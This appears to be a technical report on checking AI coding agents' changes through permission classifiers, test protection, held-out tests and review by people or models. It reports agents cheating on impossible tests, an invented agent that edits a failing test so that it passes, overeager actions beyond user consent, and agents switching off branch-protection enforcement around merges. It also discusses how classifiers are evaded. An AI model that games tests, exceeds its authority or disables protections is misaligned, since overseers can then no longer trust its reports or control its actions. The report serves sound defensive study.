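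The results above don't show what happens when an attacker studies the defence first. The agent that wrote ActPlane's test sessions could not see the enforcement systems, and the figures for Progent and VeriGuard come from benchmarks with ready-made attacks. A real attacker who learned that a company's rules matched the word `git` would avoid using it.

### What to tell an agent after a refusal

VeriGuard also compared ways of responding to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ending the task stopped every attack, but no tasks were completed. When the offending tool call was blocked without explanation, the agent completed 44.6 per cent of tasks. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan, without blocking anything, raised that to 62.1 per cent but let 11.9 per cent of attacks succeed. With both measures, the agent completed 63.3 per cent of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

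ActPlane's results support the same conclusion. When it detected a violation and gave the reason, the agent then complied in 97.7 per cent of cases, compared with 31.4 per cent after a refusal without a reason. An agent can act on "run the tests before committing", but it can't tell from "permission denied" whether a policy, a broken disk or something else blocked it.

Giving reasons for refusals has a drawback, though. The last column of the ActPlane table shows that 18 compliant sessions ended badly with reasons, compared with one without. Agents may obey mistaken refusals as readily as correct ones if they come with an explanation, so an overly broad rule does more damage when it is explained well. A detailed reason can also help a hostile agent work out what would pass.

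### A model that decides which actions need approval

Fixed rules cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. The traditional way to handle other actions is to ask the user, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more attentively than one of many requests to run a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, so those users avoid the requests altogether.

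In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes these decisions. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no approval. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, because hostile text is most likely to appear there.

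This partly covers `reset.sh`. The agent wrote the script with a tool call, so the classifier receives its text, and it has instructions to judge what a script does rather than the command that starts it. If the script had already been in the repository, the classifier would probably have received only its name.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

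| Stage | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 (%) | Real overeager actions missed, of 52 (%) | Artificial data leaks missed, of 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| With careful reasoning | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The reasoning stage makes auto mode bearable, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The estimated miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

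Whether 17 per cent is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. They were working in a test environment on somebody else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, but a developer would have to be far more careful to close a gap that large.

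Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, came closer to testing an attacker who adapts. It looked for attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. However, Apollo ran the unseen attacks against both versions, so they were not a new attempt to defeat the stronger one.

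In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the same models with permission checks off, so the test could show little benefit from auto mode. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model.

### How the classifier's errors differ from those of fixed rules

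A rule that protects the reference invoices returns the same result whatever the user said and however the agent argues. If its author left out a case, the rule fails every time that case comes up. An attacker who finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly, but engineers can also reproduce the failure, correct the rule and add a test. A classifier's mistakes are harder to list. It may block one deletion and later allow a slightly different one, and Anthropic says it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes the errors about consent without doing more harm than good.

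The classifier does better on dangers that no written rule covers. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode detected the mismatch. A fixed rule could forbid that role, but someone would have to anticipate it and every other role that is too powerful for some request.

Fixed rules also depend on how well people maintain them. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do practically anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules but keeps the narrow ones, which it applies before the classifier runs.

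It makes sense to use both a classifier and fixed controls such as a firewall, following Baracaldo's division between strict and fuzzy rules, but the order matters. Anthropic says the classifier is never supposed to approve sending company data to an outside address, but the classifier still has to identify which actions do that. A firewall with a short list of allowed addresses blocks all others without that judgment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand.

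### The invoice page: the script and the edited test

Suppose the invented shop has these checks in place before the agent finishes its change. A kernel rule protects the reference invoices, a firewall allows connections only to the code host, the package registry and the model provider, and a classifier screens the remaining commands.

The agent adds the caching package, and the test for new payments fails. It concludes that the reference invoices are out of date, writes `reset.sh` and runs it. The classifier allows the command because the developer wrote "clear out any old test data if you need to". The kernel rule then blocks the first deletion and returns its reason: "Accountants checked these by hand. Do not change or delete them."

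The agent accepts the explanation and leaves the invoices alone. It still has a failing test, so it edits the test file in its own copy of the repository to allow the sixty-second delay. The kernel rule covers a different folder, the firewall has no connection to check, and edits to the project's own files don't go to the classifier. The agent runs the tests again, and they pass.

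## Checking the change before it is merged

The agent ran the invented shop's tests on its own machine, where it could edit them. When it opens the pull request, the pipeline runs them again on a clean machine that the agent can't reach. This catches results that the agent misreported or that depended on files left over from earlier work. It doesn't catch the sixty-second delay, because the pull request includes the edited test and the pipeline runs that version.

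### What each check catches

A typical pipeline runs several automatic checks on a pull request, and each has its own blind spots:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Wrong results in the cases somebody thought to test | Everything else |
| Type checker | Calls to functions that don't exist; text where the code needs a number | A wrong number |
| Security scanner | Known insecure patterns, passwords in the code, packages with published vulnerabilities | Flaws that match no known pattern, such as a missing permission check |
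| File limits | Edits outside the task, for example to deployment scripts | Harmful edits to permitted files |
| Package check | Invented names and unapproved packages | Harmful code in an approved package |

A type checker reads the code without running it and checks that each value has the type the code requires. It covers every path through the program, including those no test exercises, so it is good at catching calls to functions that a model has invented. Most type checkers let a programmer mark lines to be skipped, so a pipeline that accepts agents' changes should reject any new skip marks unless someone approves them.

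To limit which files may change, the pipeline lists the files in the pull request and compares them with the folders the task allows. The list of protected files must cover more than the tests themselves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines test tampering as changing anything that decides whether code is correct, including sample data, stored expected outputs and markers that skip a test. It also warns that changes to the software that runs the tests can alter which ones run.

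The package check compares the project's list of packages before and after the change. It has to include indirect packages, which are the ones a new package requires. For each addition, the pipeline confirms that the name exists in the registry. An attacker may have registered an invented name, so the pipeline also checks that the package is on the company's approved list. It then pins the exact version and its cryptographic hash so that nobody can substitute different contents later. Some packages run code during installation, so a malicious one may already have run on the agent's machine before this check. A company can avoid this by letting the agent download only from its own registry of approved packages.

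### When the check becomes a target

Human developers also fix their code after a test fails, but they usually have some idea of what the customer needs apart from the test. An agent often has only the ticket and the test results, and its harness may keep it running until the tests pass. The agent is then working toward the same tests that are used to check its change, so it may pass them without solving the customer's problem.

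Repeated attempts also weaken a gate, as the earlier calculation with fifty attempts showed. If a gate wrongly passes a flawed change 5 per cent of the time and an agent submits 20 flawed versions, the chance that at least one gets through, assuming independent attempts, is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent

An engineer who tested the gate on single submissions would measure its error rate correctly, but the gate would still wrongly pass most tasks on which the agent kept trying. Limiting the agent to five attempts would lower that share to 23 per cent, but the agent would also give up on some tasks it could have completed on the sixth.

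Real attempts aren't independent, because they share a model, a task and a set of tests. A fixed blind spot in the tests lowers the chance that at least one attempt gets through. If the tests always miss the flaw in one task out of twenty, however the agent writes the code, and always catch it in the other nineteen, 20 attempts get through no more often than one does, which is 5 per cent of the time. That chance rises if the agent learns from error messages. If each attempt's chance of getting through starts at 5 per cent and grows by one percentage point after each failure, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 96 per cent. An agent that reads the full error message each time and adjusts its code to fit is closer to this second case.

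The calculation also assumes that the agent never gets the task right. Suppose that correct changes always pass and that the agent stops as soon as a change passes. If half of its attempts are correct, about 5 per cent of the changes that pass are flawed. If one attempt in twenty is correct, about half of the changes that pass are flawed. A gate that works well on tasks that suit the agent can therefore work badly on tasks that are too hard for it.

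### How often agents cheat on tests

Researchers can measure cheating by giving agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. It tells agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that passes has broken the specification, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

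GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time on tasks from real software projects when one test expected a wrong value, and 54 per cent of the time when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time on short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong value. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated on some of the original, solvable tasks.

Retries increased honest success and cheating about equally. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

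Restricting access to the tests made more difference. When the agents couldn't see the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also completed fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well on OpenAI's models, which often left the tests unchanged and wrote code to fit them.

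In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to touch the test file, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model did every task six times, with variations in the prompt.

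| Model | Cheated, of 120 runs | Edited the test file | Clearly explained the conflict after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The agent edited the test file in only 27 of the 467 cheating runs. Read-only tests would have blocked those edits but not the other 94 per cent of cases, in which the agent changed its own code to fit the faulty test. A team that chose its protection based on how Claude Opus 4.1 behaved in 2025 would have guarded against the wrong kind of cheating for most of these models.

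Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction saying that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in 280 further runs. This suggests that much of the original cheating came from an instruction that didn't say which of its two demands came first. The tasks were tiny, though, so the added instruction may not work as well on larger ones. Zhong and colleagues found that strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests from 92 to 1 per cent on short problems, but a stricter prompt only reduced it from 66 to 54 per cent on tasks from real projects.

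Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, also found that instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. According to a summary of the model's system card in *Reward Hacking*, it cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45 and 37.5 per cent. The newer Claude models' clean record in Ozer and Nti's experiment may reflect better training, easier tasks or both.

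The effect of failure on cheating is less certain. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent. Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the results. Their planned test, which combined repeated failure with a threat of shutdown, was not significant once they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

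Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop may be more useful than warnings or pressure. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, an option that is missing when a harness accepts only a passing result. On the contradictory tests from real projects, this cut cheating from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It only slightly reduced performance on the original tasks.

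### How well passing tests predicts acceptable code

An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still write code that the project's maintainers wouldn't accept. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes by AI agents for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that grade the answers, and nearly all had passed those tests.

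The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

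Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. In others, the change passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else.

The agents were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, but it worked in their favor that METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

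Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different but valid solution. In a small check, METR found this problem in only one of 27 issues. The problem affects how strictly a company should protect its tests, because an agent that tries to edit a test is sometimes right to do so.

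Records of real pull requests cover far more code than METR's sample, but they are less direct evidence about tests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. A later version has 932,791 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), and most researchers use a subset of 33,596 from better-known projects.

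*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev, all in projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Maintainers merged 61 per cent of them. Bug fixes did somewhat worse in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which reports that maintainers rejected 46 per cent of 3,225 fixes by four of the agents.

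An agent's measured acceptance rate depends heavily on which pull requests researchers count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives OpenAI's Codex an average acceptance rate of 83 per cent and GitHub's Copilot 45 per cent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which counted only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, gives Copilot 68 per cent. The rate also depends on how the product works. Copilot turns an assigned issue into a pull request by itself, so its failures are public. An agent whose user discards bad attempts before opening a pull request would have a higher acceptance rate even if its code were no better.

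*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher rate for 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of them, but only 54.9 per cent of those merged had no further modification. Maintainers therefore accepted about 46 per cent of the 567 as the agent first submitted them.

A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study that labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the build or tests failed. Acceptance doesn't prove quality either, since a merge rate leaves out defects that users find later. METR's reviewers came closer to counting defects because they recorded whether each rejected change worked, but they were reading code that nobody had deployed.

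### Tests that somebody else controls

The simplest way to protect a test is to give it an owner other than the agent. The agent can read the test and add new ones, but it needs the owner's approval to change an existing one. The pipeline can also run the tests from the main branch against the new code. If one of them fails, the change has altered behaviour that somebody once wanted, even if the edited version of the test passes.

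This creates work whenever a company changes what the software should do, because the old tests are then supposed to fail. It also does not stop an agent from fitting its code to a test it can read. A second agent is a poor owner of the tests if it writes them from the same ticket using the same model, since it may misunderstand the ticket in the same way.

Held-out tests address the fitting problem. The company keeps some tests where the agent can't read them, and the pipeline runs them only after the agent submits its change. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The specification required features to work both separately and together. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the held-out tests combined features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests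 might check filtering, joining and grouping one at a time, while a held-out test might use all three in one query.

Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100, which means the program passed every visible test and no held-out one. More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the largest gaps grew.

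Zhao and colleagues at the AI company Weco AI call this gap a measure of "reward hacking", the pursuit of a measured score at the expense of the real goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) objects to that kind of inference, because a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones through an honest mistake. The objection is sound, and it limits what can be inferred from the gap about the agents' motives. A company deciding whether to merge the program still needs the hidden test results.

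Held-out tests gradually lose their value as the pipeline reports their results. If the agent receives the exact input and expected answer after each failure, it soon learns the test. Even if it receives only "fail", it can keep submitting changes until one passes, so the retry calculation still applies. But agents cope badly with unexplained refusals, as the VeriGuard and ActPlane experiments showed. A reasonable compromise is to name the requirement that the change broke without revealing the test's data, limit the number of submissions, and replace the tests from time to time.

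### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures whether tests would detect a fault. A tool makes a small change to working code, runs the tests and records whether any of them fails. It then restores the code and introduces another fault.

Suppose a shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its tests use orders of £20 and £80. A mutation testing tool changes "£50 or more" to "more than £50". Both tests still pass, which shows that no test covers an order of exactly £50. If the tool plants 200 faults and the tests catch 170, the mutation score is 85 per cent.

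Planting faults to check the tests is useful when an agent has written both the code and its tests, because tests that run the code without checking the result will catch few of the faults. It is slow, though. If the tests take three minutes, checking 200 faults takes ten hours, so teams often plant faults only in the lines that a pull request changes. Some planted changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and a pass mark of 100 per cent would not be sensible.

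The mutation score can become a target too, because an agent can raise it by writing tests that record whatever the program currently does. These tests fail whenever that behavior changes, even when the change corrects an error such as charging the wrong tax. A high score therefore shows that the tests detect changes, but somebody still has to check that the results they expect are right.

### Properties checked by proof

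Unlike tests, a proof can cover every possible input. An engineer might state that an invoice's balance always equals its charges minus its payments, and have a verifier like VeriGuard's try to prove this about the code that calculates the balance. If the code has a flaw that breaks this property, a sound verifier will reject it on every attempt. The retry calculation does not apply here, because the verifier's false-pass rate for that property is zero.

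The agent could still pass the check by changing the property, so the property needs an owner for the same reason a test does. The owner also has to choose the right property, because code that calculates every balance correctly can still show a balance to the wrong customer.

Proof is most practical for small pieces of code with exact rules, such as a tax calculation or a permission check. To prove something about the whole invoice page, the engineer would also have to prove that the database, the clock, the web server and the new outside package work, or assume that they do. For most changes to most websites, preventing the fault isn't worth that much work.

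### The invoice page: the edited test and the new package

The invented shop has now added the two rules it lacked. Editing an existing test requires its owner's approval, and every new package must be on an approved list.

The pull request passes the type checker. The security scanner finds no published vulnerabilities in the caching package, but this offers little reassurance because hardly anyone uses the package and nobody may have checked it for flaws. The number of tests hasn't fallen, so a gate like GitLab's would let the edited test through.

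The pipeline then runs the original test against the new code. The test records a payment, opens the invoice and finds the old balance, so it fails. An engineer also checks what the edited test no longer catches by adding a fault to the old code that delays every payment by 45 seconds. Only the original test catches it. An ordinary mutation tool might not have produced this fault, because such tools mostly swap operators and delete lines. The experiment shows that the edited test is weaker, but not whether customers would mind the delay.

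The shop also keeps a few held-out tests. One signs in as a customer, opens the invoice page, then signs in as a second customer and opens the same page. The second customer sees the first one's invoices, because the package files each stored copy under the page's address, which is the same for everybody. The visible tests missed this because each uses only one customer.

The pipeline sends the agent the requirement that customers must never see one another's invoices, but not the test. The agent changes its code to keep a separate copy for each customer, and the held-out test passes. The change could be a real repair, or it could happen to work only for the one pair of customers tested, so the engineer adds a test with several customers signed in at the same time, which also passes.

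The package check confirms that the caching package exists and that the agent has pinned its version. It also finds two dependencies of that package that the agent didn't mention in its description. None of the three packages is on the approved list. The agent's instructions allow it to stop and report a conflict instead of continuing to search for a version of the change that passes every gate. It adds a note to the pull request asking whether a sixty-second delay is acceptable and whether the shop will approve the packages.

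## Deciding who may approve the change

Tests cannot settle the questions about the sixty-second delay and the three packages in the invented shop's pull request, so somebody has to decide. Separation of duties excludes the author of a change from that decision. The author is obvious when a person writes the change, but when an agent writes it, the company has to settle whether the developer who gave the agent its task also counts as an author, and whether a second model counts as separate from the author.

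### Why a second person helps

The standard account of the rule in computing is Clark and Wilson (1987), *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about fraud and error in their records, and that accountants already had a long-standing defence against fraud and error. In their example, a company splits the purchase of goods into four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrive, but he would need accomplices if a different person did each step.

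They applied the same idea to software. No one who creates or certifies a procedure for changing the company's records should be able to run it on live data, so it takes at least two people to change what the software can do to those records. They conceded that this fails if the two conspire. Choosing the people for a task at random helps, because a conspirator can't count on being paired with an accomplice.

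The rule also catches honest mistakes, because a second person has different knowledge and isn't already convinced that the change is right. The approver also has something to lose, since an engineer who keeps approving harmful changes may lose her reputation or her job. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States personally certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for wilfully certifying a false one.

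### What current rules require

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control AC-5 | US federal systems, except the lowest-risk ones | The organisation identifies which duties to separate, documents them and sets access permissions to match |
| PCI DSS, version 4 | Companies that handle payment cards | If people review custom code by hand, someone other than the author reviews it and management approves it before release |
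| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Companies listed in the US | Management assesses its controls over financial reporting every year; at larger companies an outside auditor does too |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Service companies that choose to undergo this audit | The company authorises, tests and approves changes in a controlled way |

None of these rules requires two people to approve every pull request. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) points out that SOC 2 doesn't prescribe two-person review. A company chooses such a rule as its way of meeting the requirement, and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. Auditors of financial reports usually test the controls on software changes too, because a developer who can alter the invoicing program without anyone else's involvement can alter the accounts.

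NIST's explanation of AC-5 and the PCI DSS rule on manual reviews both predate coding agents. The first describes dividing functions among different individuals or roles, and the second refers to individuals other than the author. On a plain reading, a model is not an individual. But PCI DSS also accepts automated code review, and a company could argue that a reviewing agent fills a separate role. Until auditors settle this, a company that relies on a model as its second party is taking a risk.

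### Which supports remain

| What makes the rule work | A person approves an agent's change | A model approves a person's change | A model approves an agent's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties must miss the same flaw | Holds if the person has time to read the change | Often holds | Weak if the models share blind spots |
| A dishonest party needs an accomplice | Mostly holds, because text that fools an agent seldom fools a person | Weak, because the author can write text that misleads the model | Weak, because one hostile text may fool both |
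| The approver has something to lose | Holds | Fails for the approver | Fails for both |

Clark and Wilson's random selection of approvers doesn't help when the candidates are copies of one model, because they share the same weaknesses. A company also can't discipline a model, but it can name a person to answer for the model's approvals. This restores some accountability only if that person can examine enough of the approvals to notice a problem.

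### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose agents write 1,000 changes and 100 of them are flawed. A reviewer who misses 30 per cent of the flawed changes lets 30 through. A reviewer who shares the author's blind spots might miss 80 per cent and let 80 through. If neither rejects any good changes, 3.2 per cent of the merged changes are flawed with the first reviewer and 8.2 per cent with the second, compared with 10 per cent without review.

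These miss rates are invented, but there is reason to expect a gap. An agent can correct the flaws it detects before it opens the pull request, so most flaws that reach review are ones its model did not detect. Suppose the model can never detect about 71 of the 100 flaws, and a reviewer using the same model misses 30 per cent of the other 29, or about 9. The reviewer then misses 80 in total.

A second copy of that reviewer can't recognise the 71 flaws either, so it would reduce the 80 missed flaws only to about 74, even if its misses among the other 29 were independent of the first copy's. A different reviewer who misses 30 per cent of flaws of every kind would reduce the 80 to 24.

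### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on large sets of test questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, about 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard. More accurate models had more errors in common. Models from different suppliers can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

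Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On average, 87 per cent of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option.

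These percentages don't apply directly to code review. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, so models will sometimes agree by chance, and a code reviewer has to find a flaw rather than choose from a list.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to code review. It used 30 pieces of work, apparently generated by Claude Opus 4.6, including program code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. If errors in real changes were similar, the mixed pair would let through 43 of the 100 flawed changes instead of 57.

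That supports using a different model, but the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been the better reviewer of this material. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song, working alone, excluded one set of same-model reviews because their origin was doubtful, and could not fully verify the others. The errors were also planted, so the author's model would not necessarily have overlooked them, and the experiment may understate the danger in the worked example.

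*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9 per cent of cases, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. If code review is similar, a person and a model together will cover more than two models will. Most of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so a model is a useful addition to a human reviewer.

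### Models judging their own work

A model may also review code too leniently when it identifies the code as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models from three families and found that they rated their own patches as more correct and less risky, and approved insecure ones more often. The effect on approvals was strongest when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn in the conversation, as it does when an agent writes a change and then reviews it in the same session.

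*Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that much of models' apparent favouritism towards their own code comes from a preference for certain styles. Models chose between two solutions to short programming problems without knowing who had written them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time, but Gemini also chose Claude's in 63 per cent of the same pairs. Claude's solutions tended to include written explanations, which Claude also favoured when judging. Once the researchers removed such style differences, no model significantly preferred its own code.

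The two results are compatible, because one study presented the patch as the model's own work and the other hid the authorship. A company can easily avoid most of this favouritism by starting the reviewer in a new session without the author's conversation, but that won't remove blind spots the author and reviewer share. In Song's data, reviews in a new session scored 28.6 per cent on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, and reviews in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

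### How GitHub and GitLab count approvals

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the person who asked Copilot for a change can review the pull request, but her approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve. GitHub in effect treats her as a co-author. This is sensible because if she misunderstood the problem when she wrote the task, she will probably still misunderstand it when she reviews the result. But a developer working alone can never meet the requirement.

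GitHub can apply this rule because it records who gave Copilot the task. The ordinary rule only prevents the account that opened a pull request from approving it. GitLab has separate settings to block approval by the person who opened the request and by anyone who added code to it. If another company's agent does both from its own account, neither setting by itself blocks the developer who gave it the task. A separate account makes an agent's actions easier to trace, but it can let the same person start and approve a change unless the company using the agent adds a rule against this.

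Copilot can also be the reviewer. It used to leave only comments, but since September 2026 administrators can let its approval count towards the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. If the author adds code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a person's would. Copilot has been able to review its own agent's changes automatically since August, and the announcement mentions no exception that would stop it from approving them.

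The platform's records can also show compliance with the rule when no second person made the decision. Bashi AI, a London start-up with a three-person engineering team, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. From 3 October 2026, every change to its main branch needed approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October the company had merged 263 changes under this rule, not counting routine updates by bots, and all of them had the required approval. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, the company's technical lead.

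GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to the agents, but nobody recorded which. The evidence comes from one small company and from the person whose account the agents used, but it is unusually direct because Manji matched the approvals to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. The same account could also change the branch's protection settings, and in the preceding week agents had switched enforcement off around individual merges.

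A company can prevent this by keeping the approver's login off every machine where an agent runs. If it wants an agent to approve some changes, that agent needs its own account.

### Human review when the volume doubles

Requiring a person's approval achieves little if the person has no time to read the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied repository records and AI-use logs covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

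Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output with the change among others at the company whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level had raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. The raw number of pull requests per active developer had doubled by then. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

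| Share of pull requests (per cent) | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19 | about 84 |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number people reviewed rose from 89 to roughly 211, while the number no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Careful reviews also remained slow. Before the increase, one in ten pull requests with a commented review took longer than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through careful review.

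Less human review had no visible effect on the available measures of quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were busier after merging an AI-written change, but no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The lost reviews may not have been catching much. The damage may also take longer to appear, or take forms these measures miss, such as outages, undetected faults and code that is harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

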